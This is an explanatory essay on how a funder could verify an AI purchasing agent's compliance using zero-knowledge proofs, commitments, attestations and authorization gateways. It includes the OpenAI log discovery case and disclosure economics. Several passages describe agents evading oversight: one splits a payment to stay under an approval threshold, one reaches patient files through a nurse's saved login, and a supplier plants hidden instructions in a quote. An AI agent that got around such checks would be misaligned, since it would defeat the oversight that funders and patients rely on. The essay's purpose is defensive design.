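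Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that OpenAI's offer to search the sample first also failed. A district judge who reviews an order of this kind asks whether it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law, and MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang's rulings were neither. Stein did not have to decide whether a search would have worked just as well, so his decision should not be read as finding that full disclosure was the only way to get the evidence.

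#### What happened afterwards

The parties soon disagreed about what OpenAI had removed. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* that on 15 January Wang found that OpenAI had blacked out far too much and told it to redo the work quickly. An observer can't tell whether a black bar hides a user's address or something awkward for the operator.

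On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This was more than four times the size of the sample that OpenAI had fought to keep private.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denies that it broke an order to preserve evidence or misrepresented its ability to search, Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence.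 At the start of November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Whoever is right about the search tools, OpenAI's original offer had a weakness, because the publishers would have had to trust that OpenAI ran the agreed search on every conversation and handed over everything it found. A proof could in principle have shown this, although 20 million conversations would make it a very large computation. But a proof would not have let the publishers look through ordinary conversations for patterns they had not thought to search for, as the full sample did.

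### Why silence is no escape

A hospital that dislikes all this might prefer to send the funder nothing, but silence often makes the funder suspicious. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in a paper on warranties and product quality, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that when a seller could prove its product's quality and chooses not to, buyers have reason to assume the worst, an effect economists call unravelling.

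Suppose each operator has a quality score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Each operator knows its own score but the observer doesn't, so the observer treats every silent operator as having the average score of all silent operators.

If everyone stays silent, that average is 50. An operator that scores 80 would do better to disclose, and so would everyone else above 50. Once they do, the silent operators score between 0 and 50, and their average drops to 25. Now everyone above 25 wants to disclose, which lowers the average to 12.5. This continues until only an operator with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

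In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the damage when competitors learn a firm's secrets. Suppose disclosure costs $c$ points, and let $t$ be the score at which an operator doesn't mind either way. Everyone below $t$ stays silent, so the silent operators have an average score of $t/2$. An operator at $t$ gets $t - c$ if it discloses and $t/2$ if it doesn't. It is indifferent when

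$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 2c.$$

Operators below $2c$ stay silent. At a cost of 15, the lowest 30% of operators stay silent, and the observer treats each of them as a 15. At a cost of 3, only the lowest 6% stay silent, and the observer treats each of them as a 3. If the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses.

A high disclosure cost protects bad operators and keeps some better ones from disclosing. At a cost of 15, an operator with a score of 28 stays silent because it would get only 13 by disclosing, whereas the observer assumes a silent operator has a score of 15. If the cost falls to 3, the same operator discloses and gets 25. Every operator with a score below 18 is worse off after the change. For example, an operator with a score of 10 was previously assumed to have a score of 15 and now gets 7.

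Exposure is a large part of the burden that disclosure places on an agent's operator. A proof that exposes much less, and is easy to produce, would have the same effect as the drop from 15 to 3. The hospital can now tell the funder that it would like to share the log but can't because it contains confidential quotes. If the hospital could prove its three conditions without revealing any quotes, it could no longer use that excuse.

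#### What the model assumes

The result depends on several assumptions. Operators can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The observer knows that the evidence exists, so the model doesn't cover a hospital that might have kept no log. The observer also knows the range of scores and the cost of disclosure, which is the same for every operator. Operators care only about the observer's estimate of their score, minus what they spend on disclosure. The observer also has to notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it, which a busy funder with 200 grants may not do.

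The model also includes only the operator's losses from disclosure. Suppose the hospital loses 3 points by disclosing and its patients lose 40. A hospital that thinks only of itself will still disclose at any score above 6. The pressure to prove themselves can therefore lead operators to expose people who gain nothing from it. Law can counteract this. Gopalakrishna cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. If the law forbids every hospital to send patients' details to a funder, withholding them is not a sign that a hospital has something to hide.

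### Arrow's paradox and a reader that forgets

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a related difficulty in selling information. A buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Suppose the hospital's staff have spent a year refining the agent's purchasing instructions, and another hospital offers to buy them. The buyer reasonably asks to read them first, but it can then decline to pay and copy what it remembers.

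*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the resulting stand-off, in which the seller won't disclose the information until the buyer pays, and the buyer won't pay until it knows what it is buying. The funder similarly can't judge the log without reading it, and it can't return what it has learned if the hospital later regrets the arrangement. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets the seller sue, but it may be hard to prove that a buyer took an idea from a particular document.

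*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents handle the disclosure. An inventor and an investor each instruct an agent, and both agents run inside secure hardware, a protected part of a computer designed so that outsiders can't see or change what happens there. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the program releases the agreement to both people. If they don't, the investor learns nothing it could use. Because the investor can't take the idea without paying, the inventor's best strategy is to let its agent reveal everything.

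The agents might still make mistakes, such as paying too much or accepting too little for an invention. Stephenson and colleagues include such errors in their economic model and find that a cap on the investor's budget and a minimum acceptable offer preserve most of the benefit. When an invention is worth more than the hardware can safely protect, the inventor should reveal only part of it, which in the model is still better than revealing nothing. These are theoretical results, and *Security awareness in LLM agents* notes that the guarantees hold only if the hardware and the program are as secure as the parties assume.

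The hospital and the funder could try something similar. An agent working for the funder would read the entire log inside the secure hardware and report whether the hospital met the three conditions. The program would then erase the log so that the agent couldn't keep it. The funder could also tell its agent to flag anything that looks like an attempt to get around the rules, so it might catch the twelve payments of €990.

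Both sides would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the funder would depend on its agent's judgement. A supplier could hide instructions to that agent in a quote, just as it could with the purchasing agent. Because the agent is free to report anything suspicious, its reports could also expose private information again. If it reports that one supplier sent twelve invoices for €990, the funder learns that supplier's prices, and an agent with broad instructions might reveal much more.

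## Proof: showing that an agreed condition held and nothing more

An agent that reads the log for the funder can reveal too much because nobody decides in advance what it will report. With a proof, the hospital and the funder agree in advance on what the funder will learn, which for condition (a) is only whether the total was at most €50,000. The funder doesn't have to trust the hospital to produce the proof honestly, because a false claim would fail the check.

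### Other things people call proof

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do a certain thing, whatever input it receives. Kroll and colleagues note that researchers have verified entire operating systems with this technique, called software verification. A proof about the hospital's grant covers only one month's payments, and the agent could still spend €80,000 the next month. But it is much easier to produce, because anyone can add up 40 payments without knowing why the agent made them, while nobody can currently verify how a large language model will behave in every situation. The hospital could instead verify a small program between the agent and the bank that blocks payments above the limit, though the funder would then need evidence that this program was running.

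A digital signature is no substitute either, since the hospital can validly sign a false total.

The hospital could also hire an auditor to read the log and certify that the agent kept to the conditions. The funder would have to rely on the auditor's word, and the auditor would see every quote. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a sales contractor who wants to show a business partner that she has paid enough tax on her sales, without revealing her prices. Normally, someone they both trust would have to look at her books. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need, although her partner must still trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof.

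### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. A prover, here the hospital, wants to convince a verifier, here the funder, that a statement is true. The prover also holds private data that make it true, which cryptographers call the witness. For condition (a), the witness consists of the 40 amounts and the random numbers that hide them in their commitments. A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

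- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the verifier rejects, however the prover tries to cheat, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** if the statement is true, the verifier learns nothing except that it is true.

The third property needs a more exact definition, because "learns nothing" is vague. Liu and Green (2025), in *zk-agreements*, a system for settling confidential contracts, give the standard one. A program called Prove takes the statement $x$ and the witness $w$ and outputs a proof. The proof is zero-knowledge if there is another program, the simulator, that receives only $x$ and produces output that nobody can feasibly tell apart from a real proof:

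$$\mathrm{Sim}(x) \approx \mathrm{Prove}(x, w)$$

If the funder could have produced something just like the hospital's proof without knowing any of the payments, it can't have learned anything about them from the real proof.

Running the simulator would not help a dishonest hospital cheat, because the simulator has an advantage that a real prover lacks. It is like a student who writes her answers first and then chooses exam questions to fit them. Her perfect score looks like anyone else's, but it would not convince anyone who knew how she got it.

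### A proof with three colours

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a protocol in which all three properties are easy to see. Take a diagram of dots in which 20 lines each connect two dots. The prover claims that it is possible to colour every dot red, green or blue so that no line connects two dots of the same colour. It knows such a colouring but wants to keep it secret. They repeat the following steps many times:

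1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that red might become blue and blue might become green. It then commits to the new colour of each dot separately.
2. The verifier picks one of the 20 lines at random.
3. The prover opens the commitments for the two dots on that line.
4. The verifier checks that it sees two different colours.

If the claim is false, at least one line must connect two dots of the same colour, and the verifier picks that line with a probability of at least 1/20. The commitments stop the prover from changing a colour after it hears which line the verifier picked. A cheat therefore survives one round with probability at most 19/20, and 200 rounds with probability at most

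$$\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{200} \approx 0.000035,$$

or about one chance in 28,500.

An honest prover reveals nothing about the colouring itself, because in each round the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random. Red in one round has no connection with red in the next. If the prover didn't swap the colours each time, the verifier could ask about one line after another and work out the whole colouring.

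The simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick, without knowing a colouring. It commits to two different colours for the dots at the ends of that line and fills in the other dots arbitrarily. If the guess is wrong, it throws the round away and tries again. After about 20 attempts on average, it has a round that looks like a real one. A real prover can't do this, because the verifier would notice the failed rounds.

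Goldreich and his co-authors also showed that the method works for any statement whose evidence a computer can check quickly, because every such statement can be translated into a colouring problem. The hospital could in principle turn condition (a) into an enormous diagram of dots, but there are more direct methods for sums of money.

### The same idea with numbers

Many of these methods build on a protocol by Claus Schnorr, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret number. Gopalakrishna gives a small example in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The secret is 7, and the prover publishes 13, the remainder of $2^7 = 128$. Anyone could work back from 13 to 7 by trying a few powers of 2, but for numbers with dozens of digits nobody knows a feasible way to do this on an ordinary computer.

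1. The prover picks a random number, say 3, and sends $2^3 = 8$.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 5.
3. The prover calculates $3 + 5 \times 7 = 38$. Because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, it can subtract 33 and send 5.
4. The verifier checks that $2^5$ and $8 \times 13^5$ leave the same remainder. Both leave 9, so it accepts.

The random 3 hides the 7 in the prover's answer. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to only one challenge, because two correct answers to different challenges for the same first message are enough to calculate the secret. A cheater must therefore guess the challenge, which succeeds one time in 11 here and practically never with numbers of realistic size.

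The simulator chooses the challenge itself. It might start with a challenge of 2 and an answer of 4, and then look for a first message that fits. A first message of 2 works, because $2^4$ and $2 \times 13^2$ both leave a remainder of 16. The exchange passes the check even though the simulator never used the 7.

The hospital would rather send the funder one file than answer its challenges live. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenge itself, as a hash of its first message and the statement. The prover can't choose the challenge first, because any change to the message changes the hash. But a dishonest prover can now try as often as it likes without anyone noticing. In the colouring protocol, it would need about 28,500 attempts to get past 200 rounds, which a computer could make easily. The probability of a successful cheat must therefore be far smaller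 without a live verifier. With 20 lines, about 1,730 rounds would reduce it to one in $2^{128}$, a common standard in cryptography.

### Proving that the hospital spent at most €50,000

For condition (a), the hospital needs commitments that the funder can add up without opening them. Pedersen commitments have this property. To commit to an amount $v$, the hospital picks a random number $r$ and computes

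$$C = vG + rH.$$

$G$ and $H$ are two fixed public points on a mathematical curve. Anyone can add points and multiply them by numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to work out which number a point was multiplied by, or which multiple of $G$ equals $H$. For every possible amount there is a random number that gives the same $C$, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the payment. The protection against cheating is weaker, because a hospital that found the relation between $G$ and $H$ could open $C$ as any amount. A large quantum computer could probably find that relation, which would let operators forge new proofs but would not expose the amounts hidden in old ones.

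With the amounts in whole euros, the proof takes four steps:

1. The hospital commits to each of the 40 payments and sends the commitments $C_1$ to $C_{40}$ to the funder when the month closes.
2. It attaches a range proof to each commitment, which shows that the hidden amount lies between 0 and 65,535, the largest number that 16 binary digits can express.
3. The funder adds the commitments. The hidden amounts and the random numbers add up separately, so the result is a commitment to the total:

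$$C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_{40} = 43{,}200\,G + R\,H$$

where $R$ is the sum of the random numbers. The funder can compute this point without knowing €43,200 or $R$.

4. The funder subtracts the result from $50{,}000\,G$:

$$D = 50{,}000\,G - (C_1 + \dots + C_{40}) = 6{,}800\,G - R\,H$$

$D$ is a commitment to the €6,800 that the hospital didn't spend. The hospital attaches one more range proof, which shows that the number hidden in $D$ also lies between 0 and 65,535, so the total is at most €50,000.

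Step 2 is necessary because a commitment can also hide a negative amount. Without it, a hospital that had spent €51,000 could add an invented payment of −€5,000 to lower its apparent total to €46,000.

#### How a range proof works

A payment of €990, for example, is 0000001111011110 in 16-digit binary. The hospital commits to each digit separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1. The funder multiplies the digit commitments by their place values (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32,768), adds them, and checks that the result equals the commitment to the payment. For this check to work, the hospital chooses the random numbers in the digit commitments so that, multiplied by the same place values, they add up to the random number in the payment commitment.

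The hospital must not reveal which digits are 1, and it uses the simulator to hide this. A commitment to a digit has the form $B = bG + sH$, where $b$ is the digit and $s$ is a random number. If the digit is 0, then $B$ is a multiple of $H$, and if it is 1, then $B - G$ is a multiple of $H$. Because the hospital knows $s$, it can give an honest Schnorr proof for whichever case is true, and it simulates a proof for the other. It can choose one of the two challenges, but the two must add up to the challenge it receives, so it can simulate one proof but not both. Both proofs pass, and the funder can't tell which one the hospital simulated.

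#### Why a total of €51,000 fails

If the payments came to €51,000, $D$ would hide −1,000. The numbers in these commitments wrap around like the hours on a clock, but only after a number with more than 70 digits. −1,000 is therefore the same as that number minus 1,000, which is far too large for 16 binary digits. The hospital could commit to the digits of a smaller number, but they would not add up to $D$. If it made up the difference with a "digit" larger than 1, it could not prove that the digit was 0 or 1. Gopalakrishna tried this with a digit of 2, and the program rejected all 2,000 randomised forgeries. That mainly tests for mistakes in the code, because the security depends on the mathematics.

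#### What the proof costs and what it reveals

Gopalakrishna's digit-by-digit proof of a 16-digit range was 14.1 kilobytes and took 362 milliseconds to produce. Bulletproofs, a more compact method from 2018, cut this to 544 bytes and 3.3 milliseconds, though part of the speedup came from using a faster programming language. With Bulletproofs, the hospital's 41 range proofs would take up about 22 kilobytes, and the funder could check them all in about 25 milliseconds. Bulletproofs can also combine range proofs, and by the size formula that Gopalakrishna confirmed, a single 928-byte proof would cover all 41. Counting in cents would require a larger range but would still take little space and time.

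The funder does also learn that there were 40 payments, which the hospital could hide by adding commitments to payments of €0. A greater danger is that the funder might ask for more proofs. Each proof reveals only one fact, but the funder could find the total to the euro with 16 well-chosen questions, first asking whether it was at most €50,000, then whether it was at most €25,000, and so on. The hospital should therefore agree in advance how many facts it will prove.

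### Approved suppliers and patient files

For condition (b), the hospital has to show that every payee is on the approved list without revealing which supplier it paid. Suppose each supplier has a number and the list contains only 17, 23 and 41. If $p$ is the number of the payee, then

$$(p-17)^2 \times (p-23)^2 \times (p-41)^2 = 0$$

exactly when the payee is on the list. The hospital can commit to $p$ and prove that the equation holds.

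*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) turns whole policies into equations in this way. A condition is true when its expression equals zero. For example, two numbers are equal when the square of their difference is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. "And" becomes addition, because numbers that can't be negative add up to zero only if all of them are zero. The hospital could therefore add the expressions for all 40 payees and prove that the sum is zero.

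With thousands of suppliers, the product would become very long. The funder could instead arrange the list as a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The hospital would prove that it knows a chain of hashes leading from its payee to that last hash. For 4,096 suppliers, the chain has only 12 steps. Liu and Green use the same kind of proof to show that a confidential contract is among those registered on a public ledger.

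Condition (c) needs a similar check on all 1,200 actions, to show that each belongs to a permitted type and that opening a patient file isn't a permitted type. This check covers thirty times as many entries as the one for condition (b). The proof covers only the actions that the log recorded.

### From cryptography to public decisions

In 2017, Kroll and colleagues brought these tools into the debate about governing automated decisions. Legal scholars had long called for more transparency, often in the form of published source code. Kroll and colleagues thought this insufficient, partly because code can be complex. The code of a machine-learning system also shows how the system learned but not the rule it arrived at, and a person who reads the official rule can't be sure that the authority applied it to their case.

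In one protocol, an authority publishes a commitment to its rule, in the form of a computer program, before it makes any decisions. For each decision, it then publishes commitments to the information it used and to the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed rule, applied to that information, gives that outcome. Anyone can check that the authority used the same rule for everyone, without seeing the rule or anybody's data. Committing to the rule first prevents a corrupt tax office, for example, from choosing the people it wants to audit and then writing a rule that selects them.

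Kroll and colleagues apply this to the lottery through which the United States grants visas to 50,000 people a year. Some applicants suspect that the government rigs it, and winners may face reprisals from people who believe the winners secretly worked for the United States. Publishing the program would not let anyone check the draw by repeating it, because the program takes its random numbers from the computer it runs on. Publishing the list of entrants would expose people who want to keep their applications private. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all the random choices from a single starting number, to which the authority and outside sources both contribute, so that the authority could prove it ran the draw correctly.

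Disclosure can still follow a proof. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the authority to open its commitments, and can then check that the rule and the data are the ones the authority fixed at the time. Similarly, the hospital could give the funder proofs every month and disclose the full log only in a serious dispute.

An ordinary program makes the draw in the visa lottery, so the authority can prove that it carried out the whole decision correctly. Such a proof would take vastly more computation for the hospital's agent, which runs on a language model, so the hospital proves facts about the payments but not how the agent chose them. Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some uses, and their redesigned lottery was only a proposal.

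### Systems built for agents

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, August 2025) proposed that agents prove they comply with a policy before they act. In one example, agents have clearance levels and documents have secrecy levels, both from 1 to 4, and an agent must prove that its clearance level minus the document's secrecy level is not negative. The hospital's spending proof uses the same kind of subtraction. The design also includes digital identities for agents and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, but its proofs rely on a problem that a quantum computer could solve.

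Adapala and Alugubelly tested Aegis only in a simulation of 1,000 agents, after they had trouble getting real cryptographic software to work. They report a median time of 2.79 seconds to produce a proof, but the simulation drew these times at random from a distribution they had chosen to have roughly that median. None of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never changed their approach, and since the simulation ran no real proofs, it could not have revealed a flaw in one. These results are little evidence of how well Aegis would work in practice.

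Gopalakrishna built the Proof Gateway, which does run real proofs. It is a small program, without a language model, that stands between two agents. When one agent needs to know something about the other's data, the gateway issues a single-use number. A program next to the data then produces a proof tied to that number, the two agents, the current version of the rule and the particular action, so an agent can't reuse an old proof for a new order. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order of $7.35 million is within a limit of $10 million. The agent that checks the risk learns that it may approve the order, but doesn't learn the order's size.

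On a single virtual processor, the gateway took 6.2 milliseconds to produce a 608-byte proof for amounts of up to 32 bits and 1.0 millisecond to check it. This is fast enough for a check before every payment, so a gateway in front of the hospital's bank account could require proof that each new payment would keep the total within €50,000. The gateway would block a payment that took the total over the limit, rather than leaving the funder to discover the breach at the end of the month.

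The system also passed eleven attack experiments and nineteen checks across two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another. The measurements cover spending limits and similar thresholds, so they support condition (a) fairly directly. Gopalakrishna includes lists of approved values in the design but leaves timing them to future work, so the time needed to prove condition (b) is less certain. Rules that require judgement, such as whether a message is suitable for a client, can't be expressed as arithmetic. Outsiders can also see when agents request proofs and for which rule, so they might infer that the hospital has an emergency from a burst of spending checks at three in the morning.

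Gabbay's proposal is more general. Any action an agent proposes could carry a certificate of validity, which names the policy and the action and contains a proof that the action satisfies the policy. The recipient would reject any action without a valid certificate. Because the proof concerns the action, it doesn't matter how the agent was built or whether anyone can inspect it. Gabbay proves that the translation from logic to equations is correct and shows that it can handle calculations with repeated steps. The core mathematics is in place, but Gabbay has not implemented the scheme or measured the resources it would need. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate can't show that the policy is a good one.

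*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, July 2026; published in a journal in September 2026) presents a prototype for proving that an individual request is permitted. The bank may know that a request comes from the hospital's agent, and the hospital may have allowed the agent to make purchases, but neither fact shows that this payment is within the rules. The proposal therefore ties each proof to the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy. If the request were left out, an agent could obtain a proof for a harmless order and attach it to a forbidden one.

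The prototype does part of this. Each proof shows that private information about the agent satisfies a rule, and is tied to the agent's secret key and a hash of its plan. A separate gateway rejects proofs that the agent has already used. Producing a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it 309, but these times include starting the software, so they are not comparable with Gopalakrishna's. The rule is built into the program, and the proof doesn't yet identify which version of the policy it used.

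The prototype uses the Groth16 proof system, which needs a trusted setup. Someone has to generate its public keys from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. If the hospital did this alone, the funder would again have to trust the hospital. Bulletproofs need no such setup, which makes them a better choice for two parties who don't trust each other.

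Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave two of the hardest problems unsolved. Their prototype doesn't tie the proof to the circumstances at the time of payment, so the agent might prove at nine o'clock that a supplier is approved and pay it at ten, after the funder has removed it from the list. The prototype also doesn't show that the agent carries out the request it received permission for. An agent could get a valid proof for a payment of €900 to one supplier and then, if nothing else stops it, send the money to another.

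## What a valid proof does not establish

Even if the funder's program accepts the hospital's proofs for all three conditions, the agent may still have spent more than €50,000 or read a patient's file. The proofs may rest on false figures or a badly worded question, or omit actions that were never logged. Occasionally, the program that checks them is also faulty.

### When the committed figures are wrong

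The spending proof shows that 40 committed amounts add up to at most €50,000, but not that these are the amounts the bank paid out. Suppose the agent paid €9,900 for an ultrasound probe and the hospital committed to €990. The real total is €52,110, but the hospital can still produce a valid proof because the committed amounts total €43,200. This is the source gap, the difference between the data a proof covers and what actually happened. Gopalakrishna considers it a more serious limit on proofs about agents than the time they take to produce.

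The most direct fix is for the bank, which knows every amount, to make the commitments itself and sign them. The funder then checks the signature along with the range proofs. The signature has to cover the whole month, because if the bank signs each payment separately, the hospital can hand over 40 signed payments and withhold a forty-first. The funder now has to trust the bank, but a bank has little reason to lie for a hospital. The bank would also have to build a new service for one funder, which it has little reason to do.

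The hospital can also prove, without the bank's help, what the bank's website showed. TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, is not enough alone. When the hospital logs in, TLS lets it verify that the statement on its screen came from the bank. But the hospital can't use TLS to prove this to anyone else, because both ends of the connection hold the same secret keys and the hospital could have written the bank's reply itself.

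*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and Malvai, 2019) solves this by letting the observer's computer take part in the connection. That computer holds a share of the key that authenticates the bank's messages, and gives it up only after the hospital has committed to the messages it received, when it is too late to invent different ones. The hospital can then prove a statement about the committed page, such as that the month's total is at most €50,000, without revealing the page. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) describes a related protocol that also requires no changes at the bank.

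If the funder's own computer holds the share, the funder has to trust only the bank and the software, but its computer must be online whenever the hospital fetches a statement. A separate notary could hold the share instead, but the funder would then have to trust the notary not to give it to the hospital early, which would let the hospital forge any statement. The hospital also chooses which account to show, so a payment from a second account would not appear.

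#### Binding an attestation to a proof

Gopalakrishna's own repair concerns the program that reads the figures. A known program fetches the total from the bank and commits to it inside secure hardware, and the hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. It isn't enough to send the attestation alongside the proof, because the hospital could attach a genuine attestation from one run to a proof from another. The Proof Gateway therefore binds each to the other:

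1. The gateway issues a single-use number.
2. The program commits to the total. The hardware then signs an attestation that includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the single-use number and the action that needs approval.
3. The program hashes the attestation and feeds the result into the calculation of the challenge for its zero-knowledge proof.

If the hospital swaps the attestation, the challenge changes and the proof fails. If it swaps the commitment, the hash in the attestation no longer matches it. Whoever signs the spending rule also signs the fingerprint of the only program allowed to produce the proof, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own.

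Gopalakrishna tested the system only against a mock authority, software that stands in for the hardware's signing key. The tests show that the parts fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatched ones, but not that the system would stop a forger, because anyone could work out the mock key. Tests on real hardware from Amazon and Google are still to come.

Even with real hardware, the attestation identifies the program but not the data it received. Amazon's secure environment has no network connection of its own, so the bank's figures would reach it through a host computer that the hospital may control. Gopalakrishna proposes running the encrypted connection from the bank directly into the secure environment and including the means of recognising the bank in the attested program. The host could then delay or block the figures but not change them. Gopalakrishna specifies this arrangement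 but hasn't built or measured it. The funder would have to trust the bank, the chip's manufacturer and the program's authors.

All of these repairs cover only what the bank's records contain. The records show that €900 went to a glove supplier, but not whether any gloves arrived.

### Proving that no file was opened

Condition (c) is harder to prove than the spending limit because it requires proving that something did not happen. A proof about the 1,200 logged actions cannot show that the agent opened no file unless opening a file always creates a log entry. The coverage gap is the possibility that the agent took actions that were not logged.

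The bank can independently check whether the agent kept to its spending limit, since every payment from the account passes through it. Usually no outside party can do the same for access to patient files. The agent might reach them through its own login, a nurse's login saved on the same machine, a backup copy, or a second agent that it asks for help. The hospital has to record or block each of these routes. Gopalakrishna similarly requires the Proof Gateway to refuse any governed action that arrives without a valid proof, because a proof can't restrain an agent that can bypass it.

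One can test whether a route is closed. Gopalakrishna checked that a network rule isolated the program that produces the proofs by confirming that connections failed with the rule in place and succeeded without it. The hospital could run the same test on connections from the agent's machine to the patient-file system, but the test would cover only the routes that somebody remembers to try.

The routes can also change after the test. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate stays valid under the security systems Zhou reviews. A purchasing agent could similarly gain a document-search tool that might reach patients' files.

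Zhou's remedy puts a hash of the agent's full tool list into its certificate. Whenever the agent asks for access, the system hashes the current list and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate, so a new tool requires fresh approval from a person or organisation. For open-source tools, the hash includes the code. For closed-source tools, it includes only the public description, such as the name and version, so a supplier could change what the tool does without changing the hash. Zhou reports that the system detected all seven attacks in one set of tests without a false alarm, but Zhou chose the attacks. The check covers only the tools on the list, so it wouldn't cover a nurse's saved login.

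The hospital could also commit to a second record, the patient-file system's own access log, and prove that the agent's account doesn't appear in it. But if the agent used the nurse's login, the access would appear under the nurse's account.

Whichever of these the hospital chooses, the funder has to trust the people who run the hospital's network. They often work for the hospital, the party the funder wanted to check. An outside firm could test and certify the network instead, but the funder would then have to trust that firm.

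### Keeping the rule and defeating its purpose

Suppose the hospital and the funder add a fourth condition, based on the hospital's own approval threshold, that the agent makes no payment of €1,000 or more without a staff member's approval. The agent needs €11,880 worth of wound dressings. It splits the order into twelve payments of €990 and asks nobody. The log is complete, the bank confirms every figure, and the proof is valid.

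The specification gap is the difference between the condition as written and what the parties wanted from it. An agent can meet the condition and still defeat its purpose without a bad motive. If large orders need an approval that takes three days, and the agent has been told to avoid delays, splitting a large order into smaller ones is the quickest way to comply with both the approval rule and its instructions.

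Each rewrite of the rule misses some purchases the funder would object to and stops others it wouldn't mind. For example, the parties could require approval once payments to any one supplier reach €1,000 within 30 days. The hospital could prove it followed this rule too, though the proof becomes more complicated if it has to hide which payments went to the same supplier. But the agent could spread the order over twelve suppliers, and the rule would also catch a harmless milk delivery of €300 a week.

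Translating the rule into arithmetic can also introduce a gap. "Opened a patient file" has to become a list of log entries that count as opening one. If a nurse pastes a patient's history into a message to the agent, the agent reads the history without creating any such entry. The proof is about the translation, so the funder should check the translation as carefully as the rule. Gabbay likewise notes that a certificate of validity doesn't show that the software translated the policy correctly.

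Gabbay concludes that mathematics and cryptography can't close this gap alone and that people have to manage it through governance and oversight. Gopalakrishna leaves several practical questions open, such as who writes the rules, how the parties replace an old version of them, and whether a failed proof should block a payment or send it to a person. The funder has to trust the people who drafted the conditions, who may well include its own staff.

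### Finding the total with sixteen questions

With the three gaps, the proof tells the funder too little. A series of proofs can also tell it too much. A total in whole euros below 65,536 has $2^{16}$ possible values, and a well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of them. After $k$ questions, the number of values left is

$$\frac{65{,}536}{2^k},$$

which is 1 when $k = 16$.

The funder first asks for a proof that the total is at most €32,767. The real total is €43,200, so the hospital can't produce one, and the funder learns that the total is higher. The funder next tries €49,151 and gets a valid proof, then tries €40,959 and gets none. After three questions, it knows that the total lies between €40,960 and €49,151, and after thirteen more it has the exact figure. If the parties count in cents, finding a total of up to €50,000 takes 23 questions. Every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge,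 but zero knowledge only limits what one proof reveals beyond its statement, and the funder can work out the total from which statements the hospital is able to prove.

The funder can narrow down the total this far because it can choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer. If the parties fix 16 thresholds in advance, the funder learns only which of 17 intervals contains the total, and evenly spaced intervals would each be nearly €3,900 wide. With one fixed threshold at €50,000, the funder learns only whether the hospital stayed within its budget.

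The hospital also has to check what the answers to the fixed questions would reveal. Sixteen questions, one for each binary digit of the total, would reveal the exact total even if the parties had agreed on them a year earlier. Answers about different totals can also reveal too much when combined. If the funder learns the exact total of all 40 payments and then the total without the glove order, it can subtract the second from the first to find the price of the gloves. In the spending proof from the previous section, the funder holds a separate commitment to each payment, so it could also ask its 16 questions about the gloves directly.

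The remedy is for the grant agreement to list the questions, or at least limit their number, and for the hospital to refuse any others. The hospital should count the questions about each figure across all observers, since two funders with eight answers each can pool them. A register of signed rules like Gopalakrishna's would help to enforce the limit if the hospital also had to sign each rule, because a funder that controlled the register alone could quickly publish 16 rules.

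The funder doesn't have to trust anyone new under this arrangement, but it can no longer freely follow up on an answer that worries it. The hospital still has to trust its funders not to share information with each other about questions the hospital has lost track of.

### Faults in the proof system

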